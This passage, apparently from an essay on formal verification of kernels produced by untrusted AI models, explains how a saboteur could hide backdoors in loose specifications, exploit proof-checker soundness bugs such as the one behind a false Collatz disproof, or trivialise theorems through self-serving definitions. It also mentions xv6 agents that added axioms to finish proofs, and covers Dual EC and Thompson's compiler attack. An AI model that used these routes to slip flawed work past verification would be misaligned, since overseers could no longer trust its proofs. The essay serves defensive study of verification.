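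The calculation also suggests a solution, which is to write a specification that leaves the code no choice. If *A*(*k*) contains only one value, *C*(*k*) must contain exactly that value, because the code must return something. The code then keeps secret whatever the specification keeps secret. This is why a noninterference proof such as seL4's requires removing from the specification every choice whose outcome the observing program can see. Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* lists this among the technical challenges of that work.

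For the mailbox, the specification could require the padding to be 0. The author would then have to prove that key[calls mod 32] = 0 for every key, which is false.

Padding is one of many such choices. A specification may also leave open the order in which the kernel lists files, or which error it reports when two errors apply. Even the xv6 console theorem lets the system print one of several error messages instead of a command's output, so it would permit a kernel that chose between them according to a secret. At one bit per command, leaking a 256-bit key would take 256 commands.

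Fixing all these choices makes a specification longer and more rigid. *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* (Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) takes another approach with a separation kernel, a small kernel whose main job is to isolate programs from one another. The paper keeps the abstract model but uses a stronger form of refinement, in which an observer of the implementation must not learn more than an observer of the model could. The leaking mailbox would fail this test even if the specification left the padding open. With either method, somebody has to describe what an observer can see, and the theorem doesn't cover leaks through anything missing from that description.

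### A standard with a suspected backdoor

A better specification would have blocked the mailbox backdoor. But sometimes the requirements themselves include the harmful behaviour, so correct code has to contain it. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator that Shumow and Ferguson showed in 2007 could contain a backdoor. Programs use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

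Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is infeasible. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If *s* is the generator's secret state and x(·) is the first coordinate of a point, each step does the following:

new state: *s′* = x(*sP*)

output: x(*s′Q*), without its first 16 bits

The next state will be x(*s′P*). Suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* by multiplying *Q* by a secret number *d*, so that *P* = *dQ*. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers the point *s′Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

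*d*(*s′Q*) = *s′*(*dQ*) = *s′P*

The first coordinate of this point is the next state, which determines all the generator's later output. A little more output shows which of the 65,536 possibilities was right. Someone who doesn't know *d* can't do any of this.

A model could implement Dual EC and prove that the binary computes exactly what the standard requires. The proof would be valid, and the backdoor would work only because the implementation followed the standard.

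The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the generator, according to *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering. The generator's supporters presented its mathematics as an advantage. The standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described Dual EC as its only generator "whose security is related to a hard problem in number theory", according to Project Bullrun, a website by researchers who studied the case. The cryptographer Daniel Brown had published a security argument in 2006, but it relied on *Q* being random, so it doesn't apply if somebody chose the points to fit a secret *d*.

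Early on, Schneier publicly warned in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that Shumow and Ferguson had found a weakness "that can only be described as a backdoor". Yet ANSI and ISO, two other standards bodies, also standardised the generator, and NIST did not recommend against using it until September 2013, as Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported. By then, news reports based on leaked NSA documents had appeared to confirm the suspicion. Nobody has published *d*, and Green points out that absolute proof is rare in such cases because an innocent explanation usually fits too.

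A later incident shows how little code such an attack needs. In December 2015, the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls' operating system. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* recounts that the firewalls used Dual EC and that somebody had replaced one of its constants, *Q*, which let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic. The generator's program did not have to change, so a theorem that held for any value of *Q* would have been true both before and after the attack.

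### Where the curve seeds came from

The NSA also supplied unexplained numbers for another standard, but those now appear not to hide a backdoor. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves that became the basis of very widely used digital signatures. Each curve came from a 20-byte seed, which a public procedure scrambled to produce one of the curve's coefficients. The scrambling was meant to show that nobody had picked the coefficient directly, but somebody who knew of a rare weakness could still have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

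The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joking sentence about a pay rise for himself and a colleague, and later forgot the wording. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, noted that these seeds have nothing to do with the Dual EC constants. Many people suspected the seeds anyway because of Dual EC, and Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers that suspicion understandable.

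In October 2026, Claude found the real origin of the curve seeds (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Somebody had started drand48, an ordinary Unix random number generator, from the computer's clock and tried its output 20 bytes at a time until a seed gave a valid curve. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, the most popular curve, was the 1,842nd candidate, with drand48 started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

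This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves so few choices. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The best attack anyone had suggested, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. The estimate allows for 16 curves because about half of the seeds that met all the known conditions never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda could not find out why.

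Settling this took 26 years because nobody had recorded a simple procedure. Reviewers who demand a procedure for deriving every constant in a model's specification should also count how many procedures would have looked equally natural. An author who can choose among a million innocent-looking procedures has about 20 bits of freedom, which is far too little for the attack that Bernstein and Lange described but might be enough for some other weakness.

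### What "checked in Lean" covers

People can look for all these faults by reading the statement, but models now produce theorems faster than people read them. Buzzard's post lists four checks to make before believing that a theorem is correct "because it was checked in Lean". Two are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. The other two, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, are "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" and whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official proof checker.

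A computer can do three of these, though it sometimes needs to be a large one. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic provided one with 96 cores. Buzzard also put the code in a sandbox, because compiling Lean code can run programs that delete files.

A person has to compare the formal statement with its informal meaning, which can be slow. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

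Long definitions are a bigger obstacle. In 2026 the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement it proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully. Buzzard argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

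If the author is honest, a successful proof is good evidence that the definitions are right, because a careless mistake in a definition will often make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, as with a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof is nearly worthless as evidence against a saboteur, who would deliberately choose a wrong definition that left the theorem provable.

Keles argues that people should speak of "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead of calling software "formally verified", because the latter phrase leaves out which properties were proved. When researchers said seL4 or CompCert was verified, others assumed the theorem was not vacuous or trivial, because years of work and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts then reviewed the theorems and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software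 to perhaps a thousand times what it was, which is far more than such experts can examine.

So people had been relying on what they knew about the author to judge whether the statement was the right one, which the proof checker couldn't do. With an untrusted model, they have to examine the statement itself. Keles compares software to a car, in which an engine has a precise job and a seat only has to feel right. Kernels are among the better candidates for this kind of examination because much of what they do is closer to the engine's job.

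### From prose to a formal statement

A kernel's requirements usually begin as prose, such as a Unix manual page, and somebody has to translate them into logic. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a model's translation may change the meaning without Lean detecting the change. If a model is asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd", Lean will still accept a proof of the altered statement, because there are also infinitely many primes.

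Much of their evidence concerns proofs rather than theorem statements. They gave ChatGPT a correct theorem with a wrong proof and asked for the proof in Lean. It returned a different, correct proof, so someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original proof was sound. They also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

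Mismatches of this kind hardly matter for a kernel. Mathematicians care whether the written argument is right because they want to learn from it, but a person who installs a kernel needs only the theorem, so any valid proof will do.

Their objection does apply to the statement. In spring 2026, for example, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It said that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had Lean versions. A Lean user who looked through these versions could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models.

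Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text can be faithfully translated. For each equation in a certain family, they use a text about "the smallest *n*" for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The text makes sense only if such an *n* exists. Even a machine that could tell which programs eventually stop could not decide this for every equation in the family.

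Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a method that works in every case, and a kernel team has just one specification to get right. The team can require a proof that everything the specification mentions exists, which would have exposed the empty set of clearance levels. Most quantities in a kernel also have a fixed maximum size, unlike the unknowns in those equations.

In another respect, a kernel specification is harder to translate than a theorem. Thousands of mathematicians know what Fermat's Last Theorem means and can recognise a wrong version, but few people know exactly what a particular system call should do in every case, and the manual may not cover every case.

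Translating in small pieces helps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) reports that faithful translation of Euclidean geometry proofs becomes manageable when a system splits each proof into segments and translates them separately. A specification could similarly show each sentence of the requirements next to its formal version, which makes a changed word easier to spot. A reader would still have to notice anything that both versions leave out.

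### Fixing the statement before the proof arrives

Once people trust a statement, they must check that the model has proved that exact statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, which covers code that may be designed to mislead, and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them.

With Lean's *Comparator*, a person first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. The model supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and checks that every definition the theorem statement depends on is the same in both. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that Lean's proof checker accepts it. A solution that adds an axiom or weakens the theorem will therefore fail.

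The person must also not have compiled the model's file outside the sandbox beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. Lean uses comparator for a public benchmark in which people write the problems in advance, and a problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the answer.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge itself is good. If the challenge file contained the mailbox specification, which leaves a padding byte free, comparator would accept the code that leaks the key. The challenge file and everything it imports therefore have to be trustworthy before comparator is run.

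A challenge can also leave a definition for the model to fill in, which is risky. The documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, intending the answer to be "true" or "false". The model can instead answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Similarly, if a kernel challenge let the model define who is "permitted" to read a file, the model could define "permitted" as whatever its own code's check returns, including when the check accepts the secret number. The theorem would then reduce to check = check. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, possibly a human, for any challenge that leaves a definition open.

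### Writing a specification that people can judge

Short theorems about visible behaviour, like the one for the xv6 console, are easier for a reader to check. But they still depend on the definitions of the processor, memory and devices, which can be long. A theorem about what the console prints doesn't cover data that leaves the machine another way, such as over the network.

People can write the specification themselves, which removes the untrusted model from this step. They can still make mistakes, and Dual EC suggests that they may also have hidden aims. A person who only approves a model's draft adds little protection, because someone reading a finished text is much less likely to think of what is missing.

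People would have less to write for a large kernel if the model wrote the detailed specification of every system call, which might have thousands of lines, and they wrote only a short security theorem. The theorem might state, for instance, that no sequence of calls gives a program data it has no right to read. The model would then have to prove that its detailed specification satisfies the theorem and that the code inherits the property. The seL4 proofs have this structure, although people wrote both levels. A backdoor in the detailed specification would make the security proof fail, provided that the theorem covers the harm. The theorem still depends on definitions, particularly of a "right" and of what a program can observe.

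People can also test a specification by checking that it allows examples of good behaviour and rejects a kernel that they have broken on purpose. The weak specification of the permission check would fail such a test, because it accepts a function that always returns "true". These tests depend on someone thinking of the right examples, and few people would think of a padding byte.

A more systematic test is to check, for each part of the output, whether the specification ever permits two different values when everything the observer is allowed to know is the same. Any such choice is a place where the code could put a secret. Researchers have built automatic tools on this principle for small kernels, and when a specification fails, the tools can produce a concrete example of the leak. The test would find the padding byte immediately, but it can't determine whether the policy is right. If the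 list of people allowed to read the payroll file includes someone who left the company last year, that person can still read the file, even if the specification is complete, precise and free of hidden choices.

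## Who checks the proof checker?

Even a perfect specification for the payroll file is useless if the proof checker accepts invalid proofs. A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. A bug that lets someone prove a false statement is called a soundness bug. One soundness bug is enough to let someone prove that any program meets any specification, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

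In the example of the permission check with the secret number, the author got stuck because the proof required permitted(*u*, *f*) = true for a user without permission. Suppose false is written as 0 and true as 1. If a soundness bug lets the author prove that 0 = 1, then false equals true, and so permitted(*u*, *f*) = true whatever the table of permissions contains. The author can then prove in a few lines the obligation that had stopped the backdoor.

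### Keeping the theorems and discarding the proofs

In the 1970s Robin Milner, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, led the design of a proof assistant called LCF. An earlier version had stored every step of a proof, and long proofs used up its memory. Milner decided to keep only the theorems, so he needed another way to stop people from creating a theorem without proving it.

The solution was a new programming language, ML, with abstract types. An abstract type is a kind of value that only a fixed set of functions can create. LCF has a type `thm` for theorems, and the functions that create its values are the rules of logic. One rule takes the theorems "*A* implies *B*" and "*A*" and returns the theorem "*B*":

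```
MP : thm -> thm -> thm
```

If the two inputs don't fit together, the function reports an error. Programmers can build elaborate proof-search tools on top of these functions, and a bug in such a tool may waste time but can't produce a false theorem. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, follows this design, as do the related assistants HOL4 and HOL Light. HOL Light's checker has ten rules, three axioms and only a few hundred lines of code.

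But this protection depends on the programming language. HOL Light is written in OCaml, a descendant of ML. OCaml has a function called `Obj.magic` that treats a value of any type as a value of any other. A hostile proof script could use it to turn an arbitrary value into a theorem. Nobody does this by accident, but anyone who receives a script from an untrusted model has to check that it contains no such trick, because the script runs in the same process as the checker.

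### Proofs that another program can recheck

In the late 1960s, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn started work on Automath, a system that kept the whole proof. People now say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it writes out its proofs in a language so simple that a small, independent program can check them.

Lean and Rocq work this way. They treat a proof as an expression and the statement it proves as the expression's type. For example, a proof of "*A* and *B*" is a pair whose first part proves *A* and whose second part proves *B*. If *h* is such a pair, then its first part, *h*.1, proves *A*. To check *h*.1, the checker must confirm that *h* is a pair of that type. If it skipped this step, an author could present an unrelated value *h* as a pair whose first part proves 0 = 1, and the checker would accept *h*.1 as a proof of 0 = 1.

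*What is the kernel?* explains that people can extract these expressions from Lean and verify them without trusting the code behind Lean's more convenient features. (The kernel is Lean's proof checker.) This is very useful when the author is untrusted, because the recipient can export the proof to a file with no runnable code and check it with somebody else's program on a machine the author never had access to.

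### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

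The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a missing check in how Lean's official checker handles certain data types.

Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. For instance, a tree can be a node that holds a list of smaller trees, so the type `Tree` appears inside the type `List`. To work out the rules for reasoning about trees, the checker makes a temporary copy of `List` for trees and examines that copy. Some types have a phantom parameter, an input that none of the type's values use. Phantom parameters did not appear in the temporary copy, so the official checker never examined what the user had written for them.

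The Collatz proof put a nonsensical expression in that place. The expression read a field from a value of one type as if the value had another type, much like the false pair above. The official checker accepted the expression without checking it. Nanoda did check it, but because of an unrelated bug, it didn't compare the type named in such an expression with the value's real type.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar, who had used a version of nanoda from before that fix, believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

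Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit the bug even when the recipient used comparator, the tool that checks whether a model has proved the requested theorem.

The list of axioms didn't reveal this bug either. In the xv6 project, such a list exposed the axiom that an agent had added to finish a proof. But *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) gives a proof of 0 = 1 for which Lean reports no axioms, even with its strictest checking switched on.

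An honest user would almost certainly never have run into the bug. Lean's ordinary front end rejects the nonsensical expression, so triggering the bug requires code that sends the expression straight to the checker. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, the exploit also required padding two expressions until their hashes (short numerical fingerprints) collided, which defeated the checker's record of expressions it had already examined. Every earlier version of Lean 4 had the bug, and mathematicians used Lean 4 for years without finding it. Long use is weak evidence against a soundness bug, as random tests are against a backdoor, because both can easily miss the rare input that triggers the problem.

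Some people proposed restricting the code that authors can run inside Lean. De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could write the compiled proof files directly or alter the program's memory. The checker itself has to reject bad input, wherever it comes from.

### More bugs over the summer

The Collatz bug was one of at least two soundness bugs in Lean that summer. On 22 July, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced the fix for another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if the author's code ran in the same process as the checker, so checking an exported proof with comparator was safe from it.

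After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the official checker with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. They found further programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six changes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of these mistakes.

The search for bugs continued, and de Moura published a second post-mortem on 24 August. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's official checker, in the other checkers for Lean, and in other proof assistants. Release notes in The Lean Language Reference divide Lean's soundness bugs into those that need malicious code in the same process and those that survive export to a file. The second kind could get a false proof past comparator as well, unless the recipient also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

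De Moura, quoted by Brossard, expects more cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Breitner has not yet seen a model try this unasked, and considers the reports of sneaky agents publicity stunts. His experience is somewhat reassuring about current models but is little evidence about one with a hidden aim. Models can clearly find and exploit such bugs, and the xv6 agents took easier shortcuts when they were stuck.

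### Is a second checker worth having?

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, uses the Collatz case to criticize storing proofs. Supporters defend the practice partly on the ground that a second program can recheck the proofs. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the first had missed, and nanoda had just failed to catch the one in the Collatz case. He also objects that storing proofs takes a lot of memory.

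Paulson also argues that systems with stored proofs tend to have larger checkers. Lean's has built-in rules for complicated data types, and Rocq's has built-in rules for recursive functions, which have caused several soundness bugs. Isabelle's developers instead derived such features from a few simple axioms. This is tedious, but it keeps the features outside the checker, where they can't cause a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness. Isabelle has had few soundness bugs, but more than those two. The point about size is strong, and it also matters for xv6, because people who rely on its proof rely on Rocq's checker.

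Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported the opposite experience, writing that nanoda caught all the further bugs in the first batch. The two accounts are compatible because Paulson was discussing published proofs that a checker had accepted, while the later bugs were found in a deliberate search and nobody had used them to publish a false theorem. The current version of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz disproof.

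However, neither record measures what happens when an author studies both checkers before writing the proof. The Collatz proof contained one expression that exploited two unrelated bugs at once, so a determined author can evidently fool both checkers. This is harder than fooling one, because both bugs must exist at the same time. How much harder depends on how independent the checkers are.

Some checkers are hardly independent of the official one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, with the goal of proving it correct. According to its description on Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, it derives directly from the official checker's code and is "not really an independent implementation". It had the same bug that the Collatz proof exploited. De Moura expects that trying to prove that part of lean4lean correct would have revealed the bug, but the proof had not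 got that far.

Paulson's criticism leaves out another benefit of stored proofs against a hostile author. The recipient can recheck them whenever somebody fixes a checker or writes a new one. Brossard recommends that organisations recheck their existing security proofs on the repaired checker. An author who hides a forged step in a kernel's proof therefore has to get it past future checkers as well as current ones. The kernel would be in use in the meantime, however, so the forgery might do damage before anyone notices it.

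### A proof checker written by Claude

One way to deal with bugs in a proof checker is to prove the checker correct. Claude wrote con-leche, a proof checker for Lean, and proved it consistent, under what *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. A model therefore wrote both a critical part of the software that people use to check models and the proof that it works.

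Breitner first tried a different plan, asking Claude on 30 July to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. Whenever the checker concluded that a Lean expression *e* had type *t*, it would also prove that [*e*] ∈ [*t*], where [*e*] is the set-theoretic meaning of *e*. Such a checker could have bugs, but every proof it accepted would come with a second, simpler proof. After a few weeks this design could handle a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but it was too slow for practical use.

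Con-leche avoids the extra work on each proof because its own correctness proof covers all of them in advance. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type corresponds to a member of the set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 is a type without any values, so it corresponds to the empty set:

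[0 = 1] = ∅

If con-leche accepted an expression *p* as a proof of 0 = 1, the model would have to satisfy [*p*] ∈ ∅. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can't accept any such *p*. This guarantee would have ruled out the phantom-parameter bug, along with every other programming mistake that lets a false theorem through. Even with this guarantee, con-leche uses about 30% fewer instructions than the official checker to check Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

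### What con-leche's proof depends on

The official checker, which had the bugs in July, checks con-leche's proof. If Claude had wanted to leave a hole in con-leche, it could have tried to exploit a soundness bug in the official checker to get a false correctness proof accepted. Rechecking the proof with nanoda, whose code is separate, makes this harder. Running con-leche on its own proof would add little, because a checker with a backdoor could accept the forged proof about itself. Somebody also has to read the theorem and its definitions, because a misleading statement would pass every checker.

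The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the binary that runs. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the runtime (the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs), could change con-leche's verdict. *who watches the watchers* describes a real memory bug in the runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. When a program asked to read 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime added a few bytes for its own use, and the total wrapped around to 23. The runtime then read the data into a 23-byte space.

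*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that made Lean's compiled code disagree with its logic. If a program asked for a one-byte piece of text at a very distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original text. Lean's optional `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a fact. Ilunga used it to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines. The command adds an axiom that appears in Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses, so a careful recipient can refuse the proof. But con-leche is itself a compiled program, and if a similar bug affected its answer, no list of axioms would show it.

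To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's method of checking. De Moura argues that the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a proof that both programs accept probably doesn't exploit a compiler bug.

| Part | What supports it | What people still have to trust |
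|---|---|---|
| con-leche's source code | A consistency proof by Claude | The official checker, the set theory, the theorem's statement |
| con-leche's binary | Nothing beyond the source proof | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron's source code | A proof that it refines con-leche | Aeneas, the official checker, con-leche's proof |
| con-ron's binary | Nothing beyond the source proof | The Rust compiler and runtime |

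Con-ron protects against a compiler bug but not against a mistake in con-leche's theorem, because it reuses con-leche's method. If Claude had deliberately gotten a flaw past the official checker, con-ron would probably have the same flaw.

Con-leche was soon used to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes on 80 threads and con-leche in a little over three minutes on 64. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct and listed con-leche and con-ron among the checkers used.

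The slightly older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of data type in it, so the refusal wasn't a sign of an error. Con-leche's theorem only restricts what con-leche may accept, so a program that declined every proof would satisfy it too. For someone buying a kernel, declining a valid proof is safer than accepting an invalid one, since a refusal may cause delay but doesn't let a backdoor through.

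De Moura writes that the current approach to external checking doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Lean now has a command that rechecks a project with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a hardened build of the official checker, but people will stop running it if it takes too long or needs too much memory.

### Why no system can prove itself consistent

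A better proof can't remove the assumption of set theory listed in the table. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

Call the system *T*, and write Con(*T*) for the statement that *T* has no proof of 0 = 1. Gödel constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "*T* does not prove *G*". The argument then goes as follows:

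1. If *T* proved *G*, it could also confirm that this proof exists, and so would prove that *G* is false. A consistent *T* therefore does not prove *G*.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to carry out inside *T*, so *T* proves "if Con(*T*), then *G*".
3. If *T* also proved Con(*T*), it would prove *G*, which step 1 ruled out.

A proof of this kind would not be worth much anyway. An inconsistent system proves everything, including the statement that it is consistent.

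A stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that even a small part of Lean's logic, with almost all the usual axioms removed, proves the consistency of ZF, a standard set theory. But any system used to support Lean's full logic must be at least as strong as that logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the full logic is consistent if and only if ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, remains consistent when one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Con-leche's proof has to assume a set theory of about this strength, and proving that theory consistent would require a still stronger assumption.

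In practice, this is probably the least worrying assumption in the chain. Mathematicians have studied ZFC for about a century, and inaccessible cardinals for nearly as long, without finding a contradiction. A contradiction would let someone get a false proof past every Lean checker, but it would also overturn a good part of modern mathematics. The Collatz bug was a programming mistake that left the logic intact, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a program follows the rules of a logic.

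### Verified checkers on verified compilers

Con-leche and con-ron still depend on ordinary compilers. Older research removed that dependence by proving a proof checker correct down to its machine code.

Milawa, which Jared Davis developed in the 2000s, starts with a small, simple checker. Simple checkers are slow because every proof has to spell out the most basic steps. Milawa can therefore replace its checker with a more powerful one, but only after the current checker has accepted a proof that the new one will approve only what the original could have proved. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because each such proof shows only that the new checker adds no theorems, not that the logic is consistent. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL4 that Milawa accepts only true statements when it runs on a particular verified version of the programming language Lisp, and their proof covers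 the x86 machine code.

CakeML is a version of ML with a compiler that its developers proved correct in HOL4. They also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4's logic, which gave them a proof about the compiler's binary and meant they didn't need an unverified compiler to produce it. Kumar, who later published the Collatz disproof, was one of CakeML's main developers.

Candle (2022) is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its developers, including Kumar, Myreen and Thomas Sewell, proved that every theorem it produces is true, whatever program the user runs on it. CakeML has no equivalent of `Obj.magic`, so a hostile proof script can't make a theorem out of an arbitrary value. Paulson calls Candle the ultimate choice for soundness.

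Candle's users still have to trust the mathematical description of the processor, the operating system, and some code for reading and writing data. They also have to trust the definition of what it means for a theorem to be true. HOL4 and HOL Light use essentially the same logic, so Gödel's limit also applied to Candle, and its developers had to assume a set theory.

Candle cannot directly check existing kernel proofs, because the seL4 proof is in Isabelle and the xv6 proof is in Rocq. Translating a proof of that size would be a large project, though AI models might now do much of the work.

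Candle's correctness proof depends on HOL4's checker. HOL4 is a compact system in Milner's tradition and has a good record, but it normally runs on Poly/ML, a compiler that nobody has proved correct. If Poly/ML had mistranslated the checker, HOL4 could have accepted a false proof about Candle.

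## Can honest source code still produce a subverted program?

If Poly/ML mistranslated HOL4's checker, the cause would almost certainly be an ordinary bug. But somebody could deliberately alter a compiler to mistranslate one chosen program. That program's source code would still be honest, and with a little more work the attacker could make the compiler's source look honest too.

Karger and Schell (1974), two US Air Force officers, first published the idea of hiding a backdoor in a compiler. Their paper, *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, looked for ways to attack Multics, an early operating system that many people used at once. An intruder who altered a Multics binary directly would leave no trace in the source, but would lose the backdoor as soon as someone recompiled the program. An altered compiler could add the backdoor again each time. The Multics PL/I compiler was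 itself written in PL/I, so it could also pass the alteration on to its own next version. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had tried, and noted that a foreign agent could afford several hundred times more.

### The attack in three stages

Ken Thompson built a working version for Unix and made the attack famous in a lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The target was `login`, the program that checks passwords.

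1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the source of `login`, it adds code that accepts a secret password. The source of `login` stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the extra lines.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the compiler recognises its own source, it adds both rules to the binary it produces.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, and puts the original source back.

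After the third stage, the compiler binary behaves like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is login:         add the secret password
    if source is the compiler:  add these two rules
    translate the source as usual
```

No source file contains either rule. Someone who suspects the compiler and rebuilds it from clean source has to compile that source with the existing binary, which puts both rules into the new compiler.

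The second rule needs code that can reproduce its own text. Programmers have long written such programs as a puzzle. They usually store the program's text as data and print it twice, once as code and once as the data inside that code.

The third stage works because a compiler's binary can contain information that its source lacks. Thompson gave a harmless example. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to turn this into a number, which is 10 on most machines. The compiler's source can define `\n` as `\n`, without giving the number. Somebody once had to write the number in the source, but they could delete it after compiling that version, and each compiler binary has since included the number in the next one it compiled.

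Thompson kept the code, and Russ Cox, a developer of the programming language Go, published it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on the blog research!rsc. The code, which Thompson had finished by June 1975, consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It recognises `login` by looking for one particular line of text. It does nothing when a user asks for the compiler's intermediate output, where the added code would be visible. The clean compiler is 10,724 bytes and the subverted one is 12,918.

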